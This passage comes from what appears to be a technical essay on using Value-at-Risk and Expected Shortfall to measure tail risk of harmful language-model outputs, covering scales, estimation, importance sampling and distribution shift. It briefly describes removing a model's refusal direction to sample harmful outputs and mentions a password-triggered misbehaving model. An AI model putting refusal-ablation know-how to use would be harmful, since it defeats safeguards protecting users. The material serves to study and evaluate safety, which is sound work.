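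*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures how much the log-probability of known safe answers falls during fine-tuning, rather than scoring the model's outputs. In the main experiments, at most 5% of examples may worsen by more than 0.1, which is a limit of 0.1 on VaR at *p* = 0.95, with the tail taken over prompts. The score takes little compute because it needs neither sampling nor a judge, but it is only indirect evidence of harm, since a model can become less likely to give a particular refusal because it now words its refusals differently.

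### Conversations and users

A developer can also score whole conversations. If each output has an independent 0.0001 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 outputs has about a 0.002 chance of containing a harmful one. At *p* = 0.999, VaR is 0 when the developer scores individual outputs and 1 when the developer scores conversations, while ES rises from 0.1 to 1. A safety limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies the unit.

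Scoring users can reveal harm that would be diluted by scoring the other units. Suppose that a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment gives 2% of users one harmful output in every hundred and the other users none. Only 0.02% of all outputs are harmful. If harmful outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, VaR at *p* = 0.99 is 0 and ES is 0.02. If the developer instead scores each user by the worst output they received, 2% of users score 1, and both measures are 1.

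The developer must also decide how to combine the scores of several outputs into one. Using the worst score suits harms that a single answer can cause, such as giving instructions for a weapon. A sum is better for harms that build up over several answers, such as encouraging an addiction. An average is risky for either kind, because the harmless answers in a long conversation would dilute the score of one disastrous answer.

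These larger units are harder to test. A user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a fixed list of prompts is not enough. *Estimating Tail Risks* proposes a simulated user but tests only single exchanges. Scoring users also requires guessing how much each person uses the model and for what.

### The best argument for VaR

The discussion so far takes the severity scale for granted, but harm has no natural unit. A judge who scores one answer 0.4 and another 0.8 may mean only that the second is worse. The best argument for VaR is that it needs only this ranking.

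Suppose models C and D both score 0 on 99% of outputs. In the worst 1%, C always scores 0.5, while D scores 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half. ES at *p* = 0.99 is 0.5 for C and 0.45 for D, so D looks safer. If the developer squares all the scores, which keeps their order but gives severe harm more weight, ES becomes 0.25 for C and 0.405 for D, and C looks safer. Even raising the scores to the power 1.2 is enough to reverse the ranking.

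VaR is immune to this. If *φ* is any continuous increasing function, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(\varphi(L))=\varphi(\mathrm{VaR}_p(L))$$

because stretching the scale doesn't change which output stands at the *p*-quantile. A model with a lower VaR than another can therefore never end up with a higher one. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, call this property ordinality. They also cite a proof by Fadina and colleagues that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of scores, quantiles are the only ones that have it. The plain average doesn't. According to *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026), it keeps the property only for straight-line changes, such as going from a scale of 0–1 to one of 0–100. ES is an average over the tail, so it has the same limitation.

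A limit on VaR is also easy to state and agree on. A VaR of at most 0.5 at *p* = 0.999 means that no more than one output in 1,000 is worse than an output that scores 0.5. The people who set the limit have to agree on one example of a borderline acceptable output, but not on how much worse a recipe for poison is than an insult.

However, ordinality also makes VaR insensitive to the severity of the tail. If a stretch of the scale leaves every score up to VaR unchanged and raises all the scores above it, the formula implies that VaR stays the same, however far the stretch goes. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2021) uses the name "locality" for the underlying property that changes entirely above or entirely below a quantile don't move it. The only quantile that does respond to the worst output is the maximum, the quantile at level 1, which is a poor target for tuning because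 a single terrible output among billions determines it.

VaR also does not distinguish C from D at *p* = 0.99, where it is 0 for both. At *p* = 0.994 it is 0.5 for C and 0 for D, and at *p* = 0.996 it is 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D. A small change of level therefore reverses the ranking, although no change of scale affects it. A developer who uses VaR to avoid a decision about severity still makes a similar but less visible one when choosing the level.

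Expected Shortfall and VaR still differ in robustness on any scale with a maximum score, because VaR can still jump between two scores as long as the scale gives them different values.

### Scores that carry only an order

This problem arises in practice with language-model judges. Abhishek and colleagues call their judge scores ordinal, meaning that only their order is meaningful, but ES also depends on the distances between scores. Some of those distances are conventions. Their method converts ratings from 1 to 10 into equally spaced numbers and gives implicit bias half the score of explicit bias.

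They also report ES on two scales. The first is a combined harm score *H* between 0 and 1, and the second is approximately −log(1−*H*), with a small correction that keeps it finite. On the second scale, the step from *H* = 0.99 to 1 counts twice as much as the distance from 0 to 0.99. They prefer the second scale because most models fall close together near the top of the first.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B change places between the scales. Gemini has the lower ES on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895), and Qwen has the lower ES on the other (0.967 against 0.971). These differences are tiny, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that their data can't separate some models with neighbouring results. The order of the other nine models is nearly the same on both scales, with a few ties from rounding. But the size of the differences between models depends heavily on the scale. The worst model's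 ES is five times the best model's on the logarithmic scale and only 1.3 times on the other.

Reward models are a harder case. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one of two answers to a prompt depends on the difference between the two rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt leaves these differences unchanged. The data therefore can't determine whether an answer to one prompt is better or worse than an answer to another.

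Suppose that a reward model gives a refusal to explain a poison 1 and the explanation −1, while it gives a good pasta recipe −3 and a poor one −5. If a developer pools these rewards, both recipes will be further into the tail than the poison explanation. Adding 10 to the pasta rewards would fit the training data equally well and make the poison explanation the lowest-scoring output. VaR's ordinality doesn't protect it here, because the rewards for different prompts move by different amounts. A neural network trained on many prompts may learn roughly comparable rewards, but the comparisons it is trained on don't guarantee this.

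Taking ES within each prompt avoids this difficulty. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt adds 10 to that prompt's ES for every model, so the ranking of models stays the same. This is a good reason to take ES within each prompt, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* does. Chaudhary and colleagues pool prompts, but they score outputs with sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which rate any text on one scale.

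*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, or to find a quantile of them, but not to compare models by ES, even within a prompt. Stretching the rewards unevenly can change which model has the better tail average, even if it keeps their order.

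### Ways to settle the scale

The most direct reply to the argument for VaR is to fix the severity scale before testing any model. ES requires less for this than it may seem. Suppose there are three grades of harm, with scores of 0.1 for mild, 0.4 for serious and 1 for catastrophic, and that 0.5% of outputs are at least mild, 0.1% at least serious and 0.02% catastrophic. As long as all harmful outputs fit in the tail, ES is a weighted sum of these three rates divided by the tail fraction, and the weights are the steps between the grades:

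$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.99}=\frac{0.1\times 0.005+0.3\times 0.001+0.6\times 0.0002}{0.01}=0.092$$

Choosing a scale means deciding how many mild failures are as bad as one catastrophe, which is ten in this example. People will disagree about the number, but they can discuss it. Abhishek and colleagues fixed the weights in their own scoring in advance and describe them as preferences that other users may reasonably change. Fixing the scale in advance matters because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can often choose which system wins.

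For reward models, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a reference answer for each prompt, which for harmlessness can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They subtract the refusal's reward from the answer's reward, which removes the arbitrary amount for each prompt, and then transform the difference into the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the refusal. This makes the scores interpretable, but a strong preference for a refusal doesn't necessarily indicate severe harm, since people may be just as likely to prefer a refusal to an insult as to a poison recipe.

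*InfAlign* (2024) replaces each answer's reward with the fraction of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that have a lower reward. Increasing transformations of the original rewards don't change this fraction. But the calibration removes too much information for tail risk. The reference model's calibrated rewards have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, so the worst 1% of its pasta recipes score as badly as the worst 1% of its answers about poisons.

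Chen and colleagues compute VaR or ES from human ratings, not from the machine's score. They use the score only to decide which candidate answers to discard, and for that the order of the scores is enough. A machine's scale is hard to interpret. In their example, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 may be unacceptable at work but fine in a historical study. Human ratings are expensive and also need a scale, but the developer can at least tell the raters what each grade means.

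If people disagree about which scale to use, a developer can report results on several. To see whether this is necessary, the developer can sort each model's tail scores from best to worst and compare the two lists. If one model's scores are no higher than the other's at every position, its ES is no higher on any increasing scale. If each model scores lower at some positions, some increasing scale will reverse the ranking.

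A less demanding check compares ES at *p* and at every higher level. If one model has the lower ES at all of them, it also has the lower ES at *p* on any scale that widens the gaps between scores towards the severe end, as squaring does. C and D fail this check because D has the lower ES at 0.99 but C has the lower ES at 0.995 (0.5 against 0.9). The developer therefore can't rank them without deciding how much worse an output scored 0.9 is than one scored 0.5.

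## Estimating the two measures from a finite evaluation

Once the developer has chosen a severity scale and a unit, VaR and ES have fixed values for a given model and mix of prompts, but the developer has to estimate both from a sample of scores.

### Plug-in estimates

A plug-in estimate treats the *n* sample scores as the whole distribution. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Plug-in VaR is the score at position *np*, rounded up, and plug-in ES is the average of the top *n*(1−*p*) scores. With 1,000 scores and *p* = 0.99, VaR is the 11th highest score and ES is the average of the ten highest. If *n*(1−*p*) is not a whole number, ES counts part of a score. With 150 scores and the same *p*, the tail holds 1.5 scores, so the highest counts fully and the second highest counts half.

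The number of scores in the tail matters much more than *n* itself. When *n*(1−*p*) is below one, VaR and ES both equal the highest score in the sample, so choosing between them does not change the estimate. With 1,000 scores at *p* = 0.9999, for example, the tail holds only a tenth of a score. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 outputs comes from the worst 0.01%, in which case the highest score is no higher than the true VaR. The developer needs 100,000 scores to get even ten into the tail at this level.

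Plug-in ES is too low on average at lower levels as well, because the minimisation formula uses the threshold *t* that gives the lowest value on the sample. That value can't be higher than the one the true VaR would give, and it is usually a little lower.

### Standard errors

For large samples of independent scores, the standard errors are approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p)\approx\frac{1}{f(\mathrm{VaR}_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p)\approx\frac{\sigma_+}{(1-p)\sqrt{n}}$$

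Here *f* is the density of the scores, which measures how tightly they cluster around a given value, and *σ*₊ is the standard deviation of the excess (*L*−VaR)₊, which is 0 for every score up to VaR. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) calculates how much one additional observation moves the estimate, and the first formula follows from that calculation. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2018) proves the second.

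The error in estimated VaR depends on the density of scores near VaR. By chance, the share of sampled scores below the true VaR will differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). The estimate moves further to make up this difference when fewer scores lie close to VaR. ES doesn't have this problem, because the bracket in the minimisation formula is nearly flat around the best threshold, so a small error in *t* hardly changes its value.

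Suppose that harm scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02, which makes scores near 1 practically impossible. With 1,000 scores, the formulas give these errors:

| Measure | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 0.092 | 0.0063 |
| ES at 0.99 | 0.112 | 0.0089 |
| ES at 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.0056 |

ES is harder to estimate than VaR at the same level. But ES at 0.975 is slightly easier to estimate than VaR at 0.99, because with 1,000 scores it averages the worst 25, instead of the worst ten as it would at 0.99. The Basel Committee chose 0.975 so that ES would be about as large as VaR at 0.99.

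Both formulas assume independent scores. Ten outputs from each of 100 prompts give much less information about a tail over prompts than one output from each of 1,000 prompts.

### A VaR estimate that never settles

The standard-error formula for VaR divides by the density of scores at the quantile, so it fails when no scores lie near it. Tuning for VaR tends to produce this situation. The VaR-tuned model in the earlier example scores 1 on 1% of prompts and 0.0101 on the rest, so its true VaR at *p* = 0.99 is 0.0101. In a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of failures is ten. Plug-in VaR is 0.0101 if the model fails on ten or fewer of them and 1 if it fails on more.

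| Prompts in the sample | Chance that plug-in VaR is 1 | Average plug-in ES (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 47% | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 49.7% | 0.996 |

In this example, a larger sample brings plug-in ES closer to its true value but makes plug-in VaR no more reliable. Cont and colleagues, who argue for VaR, show that plug-in VaR converges to the true value when the quantile is unique but may otherwise have no limit. The quantile is not unique here because exactly 99% of scores are at or below any number from 0.0101 up to 1.

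The problem is worse the closer the model's failure rate is to the 1% limit. If the model fails on 0.9% of prompts, the chance that the plug-in estimate of VaR is wrongly 1 is 29% with 1,000 prompts, 13% with 10,000 and well under 0.1% with 100,000. A developer with enough data can therefore estimate VaR for a model that has some margin. But minimising VaR uses up that margin, because harm moved into the worst 1% of prompts doesn't count towards VaR.

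### The case against ES for a fixed model

For a model not tuned against either measure, the comparison is often less favourable to ES. Cont and colleagues started from 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at the French bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, VaR was 8.887 million and ES was 9.291 million. They then added one more loss and varied its size. Beyond a certain point, making the loss larger no longer changed VaR, but the effect on ES kept growing in proportion to the loss.

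Under a definition from robust statistics that goes back to the statistician Frank Hampel, an estimation procedure is robust if a small change in the true distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. A small change in the true distribution can include moving a tiny share of cases any distance. Plug-in VaR is robust wherever the quantile is unique. Plug-in ES is not robust for any distribution, and neither is any other weighted average of quantiles for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, a property Acerbi and Tasche proved for ES.

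There are two reasons to doubt that Hampel's notion of robustness should decide between the two measures. First, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that it is unsuitable for risk measurement and propose a notion that captures the trade-off between robustness and sensitivity. Second, a measure that ignores extreme cases is robust partly because it leaves out the cases that risk managers worry about.

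The other reason comes from the remedy that Cont and colleagues suggest, which is to average VaR over a range of levels that stops just short of 1. This leaves out the most extreme cases and passes the test. But they point out that if the omitted share is smaller than 1/*n*, the result on *n* cases is indistinguishable from plug-in ES, so the two procedures differ only in how they would behave with more data.

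The theorem also depends on losses that can grow without limit, but harm scores stop at 1. When all the distributions considered lie between 0 and 1, ES changes continuously with the distribution, so its plug-in estimate is robust by the criterion of Cont and colleagues. VaR still fails that criterion for the VaR-tuned model, so the criterion favours ES on a bounded scale. However, continuity does not usefully limit the size of the change, since one mistaken mark among 1,000 can still move ES at *p* = 0.99 by 0.1.

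### Optimising ES on a small sample

Choosing a position by its estimated ES is riskier than estimating the ES of a fixed one. El Karoui and colleagues simulated an investor dividing her money among ten stocks, with returns drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real American stocks. She observed 250 days, about a year of trading, so at *p* = 0.95 only 12.5 days lie in the tail. She then chose the portfolio with the lowest plug-in ES for a given return. El Karoui and colleagues repeated this many times with new samples. Among portfolios with an expected daily return of 0.1%, true ES ranged from 1.3% to 4%. These were ideal conditions, with independent days and an unchanging market. El Karoui and colleagues credit Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn with showing earlier, in 2011, that ES-optimal portfolios are fragile even under such conditions.

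Sometimes the estimated ES has no minimum. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) explain why in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*. Suppose that one asset happened to earn more than another on every day in the sample. An investor who may sell assets she doesn't own can sell the worse one, buy the better one with the proceeds, and profit on every sampled day. Her estimated ES falls without limit as she does more of this. The profit looks riskless to her, but the order of the assets may be different in the next sample.

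In the extreme case where only the single worst day counts, and for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, the probability that an optimum exists for *N* assets and *T* ≥ *N* days is

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}$$

For ten assets, this gives 68% with 20 days and more than 99.9% with 40. In large portfolios the transition is sharp. *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) reports that at levels above 0.9 an investor needs at least twice as many observations as assets for an optimum to exist, and a much larger sample to make the error reasonably small. Variance, the older measure of portfolio risk, requires only slightly more observations than assets.

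This instability is a reason to distrust small samples, but hardly a reason to prefer VaR. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor found the same instability in VaR estimated by fitting a Gaussian distribution. They left plug-in VaR out of the comparison because it is often not convex, and remarked that "in a sense historical VaR is always unstable". Kondor's *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (2014) supports the Basel Committee's move to ES. It attributes the errors to large portfolios and scarce data, and recommends regularisation, which adds a penalty or constraint to discourage extreme solutions. El Karoui and colleagues tried one such method, which rules out portfolios whose ES estimate varies too much from sample to sample. In their simulations, it brought the results closer to the true optimum on average.

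### What carries over to tuning a model

A harm score can't fall below 0, so estimated ES can't go to minus infinity. But the instability that Kondor and Varga-Haszonits describe for investors with position limits still applies. An optimal portfolio exists under those limits, but it jumps from one limit to another as the sample changes. Similarly, a developer who tunes a model hard on a small evaluation can get a model that fits the few outputs in the tail and little else.

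In the exponential example, suppose that tuning only teaches the model to refuse the ten worst of the 1,000 prompts. On those 1,000 prompts, plug-in ES at 0.99 falls from about 0.111 to 0.084, because the next ten scores now make up the tail. On new prompts, ES is still 0.112. The plug-in VaR estimate also falls, from 0.091 to 0.078. The developer would need fresh prompts to discover that neither measure had really improved.

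Treating a language model's parameters as assets and evaluation prompts as observations overstates the risk of overfitting. Because a model has billions of parameters, this count would put any evaluation far beyond the limit of one asset for every two observations. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already behaves sensibly on most prompts, and developers commonly regularise it by penalising it for moving far from its starting point. A developer who only chooses among a dozen checkpoints has even less room to overfit.

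Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a bound on how much a developer can lose by choosing the candidate with the lowest plug-in ES. In the simplest case of their result, with *k* candidates and a probability of at least 1−*δ*,

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(\text{chosen})-\mathrm{ES}_p(\text{best})\le\frac{4}{1-p}\sqrt{\frac{B\log(4k/\delta)}{n}}$$

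where *B* is an upper limit on the average squared loss. The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 12 candidates to a million raises the bound by about 63%. The tail fraction does much more damage. For 12 checkpoints with average harm scores of at most 0.02, *B* can be 0.02, and 1,000 prompts at *p* = 0.99 give a bound of 4.7 with 95% confidence. That is useless on a scale that ends at 1. A bound of 0.1 would take about 2.2 million prompts. Actual errors are usually much smaller than a worst-case bound, but Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can achieve a better one without stronger assumptions.

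They also found that when losses are heavy-tailed, a single observation can make another candidate look better than one that is clearly the best. The probability of this is small but unavoidable. Bounded scores rule out heavy-tailed losses, but one output can still change the ranking of two models when the tail holds only a few failures.

Suppose a model scores 1 on 0.3% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Its ES at *p* = 0.99 is 0.3, and the standard error with 1,000 prompts is 0.17. A developer couldn't tell this model from one with an ES of 0.35 using that many prompts, and would need about 75,000 to reduce the standard error to 0.02. The true VaR is 0, and the plug-in estimate is also 0 in practically every sample. The VaR estimate has almost no error only because failures this rare don't affect VaR, so its precision is a poor reason to choose VaR for a model like this one.

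### Making rare outputs common

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for very rare harms. With *n* sampled outputs and a harm rate of *h*, the relative error in the estimated rate is about 1/√(*nh*), so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a repeated-sampling test that took more than three million outputs for each model, using 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Repeated sampling raised the share of requests that drew a harmful output from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and had a much smaller effect for Phi-4.

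The same experimenters also used a cheaper method, importance sampling. The developer samples from an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful outputs are common, and corrects for the difference. For *k* sampled outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the estimated query risk is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. If a harmful output is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the estimate equals the true query risk.

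To make the unsafe version, the experimenters averaged the model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gave a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed from the activations while the model wrote its answer. Removing too much produces answers that the original model would hardly ever give, and the corrections then vary greatly. The experimenters therefore blended the unsafe version with the original, or let it write only the opening of each answer, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

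The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most when the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it on a commercial model.

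The lowest estimates deserve less trust. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated query risk of five in a trillion, too low to check by ordinary sampling. Even at a risk of one in 1,000, 10,000 samples yield only about ten harmful outputs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

The method can also miss failures that the original model produces more often than the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a poison recipe as a plain list once in a million answers and as part of a story once in 10,000. The unsafe version writes the list in half of its answers and the story once in 100,000. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the developer will see hundreds of lists and, 99% of the time, no story. The estimate will then be about one in a million, a hundred times too low. The estimates are still correct on average, because in the remaining 1% of tests the story appears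 and the estimate is far too high.

At *p* = 0.99, the tail of a 313-request evaluation holds about three requests, however precisely the developer estimates the risk of each. A harmless rewording can change query risk by several orders of magnitude, so three requests are a very small sample of what users might type.

Importance sampling can search over prompts too. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, compares two ways to estimate how often random text would lead a small model, with one to four layers, to produce a particular word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The first method, importance sampling, oversampled prompts that made the target likely and then corrected for the oversampling. The second fitted a distribution to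 the model's internal activations or output scores and calculated the probability from that.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, reports that importance sampling was more accurate and that both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that triggers the behaviour. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret password would pose a similar difficulty.

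Methods from physics make it possible to study much rarer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports using 8 million generations to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. But the experiments measured the readability of children's stories, so it is unclear how well the methods work for harmful outputs.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

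When these methods don't reach the level of interest, a developer can extrapolate from the worst scores in the sample. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest query risk among *n* prompts in deployment by estimating the VaR of query risk at *p* = 1 − 1/*n*. They convert each query risk *q* to a score *ψ* = −log(−log *q*), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. In the far tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* should then fall roughly in a straight line as *ψ* increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

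They tested this on requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the misses were very large. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the *ψ* scores. In most tests, "query risk" meant the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation to find than the probability of any harmful answer.

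*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* confirms mathematically that this kind of forecast is usually too high, though it can be too low when the evaluation misses a rare type of failure altogether.

A developer who wants ES needs to know how the scores are distributed beyond VaR as well. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, offers a standard approximation. Above a high threshold *u*, the excesses of many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale *β* and a shape *ξ*. If a share *ζ* of scores exceeds *u*, then at any level beyond the threshold

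$$\mathrm{VaR}_p=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-p}{\zeta}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ES}_p=\mathrm{VaR}_p+\frac{\beta+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_p-u)}{1-\xi}$$

The formula for ES holds when *ξ* is below 1. It follows because, under this distribution, the excesses over VaR have the same shape *ξ* and a new scale *β* + *ξ*(VaR − *u*), so their mean is that scale divided by 1 − *ξ*. The tail ends at a maximum when *ξ* is negative, is exponential when *ξ* is 0, and is heavy when *ξ* is positive. In the exponential case, VaR is *u* + *β* log(*ζ*/(1−*p*)).

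Suppose that 1% of harm scores exceed 0.1 and that *β* is 0.05. The forecasts at *p* = 0.9999 depend heavily on the shape:

| Shape *ξ* | VaR | ES | ES minus VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 0.53 |

The ES in the last row is impossible because scores can't exceed 1. Scores with a maximum can't have a positive shape parameter *ξ* in the far tail, but a fit to moderately high scores can still produce a positive estimate. With ten scores, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error for *ξ* of about 0.3, so a developer could easily get the estimate in any row of this table. The VaR and ES forecasts would both be uncertain, and the ES forecast more so.

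Jones and colleagues in effect assume a shape of 0 for *ψ*. To get ES from their method, the developer has to convert the forecast quantiles to probabilities one by one and average those beyond *p*. Applying the formula to *ψ* and converting the result back to a probability would give a different value, because the average of the converted scores differs from the converted average. Jones and colleagues do something close to the one-by-one calculation when they draw query risks from their forecast quantiles to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output in deployment.

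The ES forecast depends heavily on the slope of the fitted line. Suppose the forecast VaR of query risk is 0.001. If *ψ* exceeds its value at VaR by an average of 0.1 in the tail, ES is about 0.002. If the average excess is 0.5, ES is about 0.04, and if it is 1, ES is about 0.14. The same VaR forecast is therefore compatible with tails whose average risk differs by a factor of about 60. Developers who report an ES forecast should give it for several slopes that fit the highest scores about equally well.

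## When deployment differs from the evaluation

Even a perfect estimate of VaR or ES describes only the evaluation distribution. The theorems of Embrechts and colleagues concern what happens as the deployment distribution approaches the evaluation distribution. In practice the two differ by some finite amount, and a developer needs to know how large that difference can be before each measure becomes unreliable.

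### Bounds from the distance between two mixes of prompts

The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of cases:

$$d=\max_A\,\left|P_{\text{dep}}(A)-P_{\text{eval}}(A)\right|$$

The distance *d* is also the smallest share of the traffic that someone would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. If coding questions make up 30% of the evaluation and 34% of real traffic, and all other prompts shrink in proportion, *d* is 0.04. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions share no cases.

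The minimisation formula shows where the earlier limit on changes in ES comes from, for scores between 0 and 1. Take the threshold *t* that is best for the evaluation distribution. ES in deployment can't exceed the bracket at this *t*, because ES is the minimum over all thresholds. The bracket differs between the two distributions only in the average excess over *t*. Each excess lies between 0 and 1, so replacing a share *d* of the traffic changes the average by at most *d*. The formula divides this by 1−*p*, and the same argument works with the distributions swapped:

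$$\left|\mathrm{ES}_p^{\text{dep}}-\mathrm{ES}_p^{\text{eval}}\right|\le\frac{d}{1-p}$$

*A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) proves this as a lemma, for losses with any fixed maximum.

For VaR, the share of scores at or below any given value changes by at most *d*. At least a share *p*+*d* of evaluation cases score no more than the evaluation's VaR at *p*+*d*. At least a share *p* of deployment cases must then do so too, which means that VaR at *p* in deployment can't be higher. Swapping the roles gives the lower limit:

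$$\mathrm{VaR}_{p-d}^{\text{eval}}\le\mathrm{VaR}_p^{\text{dep}}\le\mathrm{VaR}_{p+d}^{\text{eval}}$$

How tightly this limits VaR depends on the model. For the exponential scores with mean 0.02 from the previous section, a shift of *d* = 0.001 keeps VaR at 0.99 between 0.090 and 0.094, but could raise ES from 0.112 to as much as 0.212. VaR is the steadier measure for a model whose scores rise smoothly through the tail. But if the scores jump at *p*, as they do in a VaR-tuned model, the upper limit on VaR is the top of the jump, however small *d* is.

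Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, prove a sharper upper limit for ES. When *d* is smaller than the tail fraction,

$$\mathrm{ES}_p^{\text{dep}}\le\frac{d}{1-p}+\left(1-\frac{d}{1-p}\right)\mathrm{ES}_{p+d}^{\text{eval}}$$

In the worst case, prompts that score 1 replace a share *d* of harmless traffic and displace the lowest scores in the tail. In the exponential example, this lowers the limit from 0.212 to 0.203. Once *d* reaches the tail fraction, the maximum score is the only limit left.

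At *p* = 0.999, a shift of 0.0001 moves ES by at most 0.1, but a shift of 0.001 can move it across the full range of scores. For example, if a model scores 0 on every evaluation prompt, and 0.1% of real traffic consists of new prompts on which it scores 1, its ES at 0.999 goes from 0 to 1. Continuity is of little practical use for shifts this large, and few developers can expect to know their future traffic to within 0.1%.

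Sampling error uses up part of the same allowance. Pariente and Indelman apply their theorem to a sample of *n* scores by treating the sample as a distribution that is, with probability at least 1−*δ*, within √(log(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) of the true one. For 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, this distance is 0.039, nearly four times the tail fraction of 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million scores. Typical errors are much smaller, since this limit has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to add the full limit to *d*.

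### ES as a worst case over prompt mixes

Embrechts and colleagues also use a second formula for ES, its dual form, which describes a different kind of shift:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L)=\max_Q E_Q(L)\quad\text{over all mixes } Q \text{ with } Q(A)\le\frac{P_{\text{eval}}(A)}{1-p}\text{ for every set of cases } A$$

ES is the highest average harm across all prompt mixes that make no case more than 1/(1−*p*) times as common as it was in the evaluation. The mix with the highest average keeps only the worst 1−*p* of cases and makes each 1/(1−*p*) times as common, so its average harm is the average over the tail, which is ES.

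If a model has an ES of 0.092 at *p* = 0.99, its average harm in deployment can't exceed 0.092 as long as no kind of prompt becomes more than 100 times as common as it was in the evaluation. VaR provides no such limit. The VaR-tuned model that fails on 1% of prompts has a VaR of 0.0101, but its average harm would be 1 if those prompts became 100 times as common and so made up all the traffic.

ES is the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share 1−*p* of the population. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) uses this fact to protect subgroups. At *p* = 0.99, no group of users who contribute 1% or more of the evaluation prompts can have an average harm above ES, even if the developer never thought to check that group.

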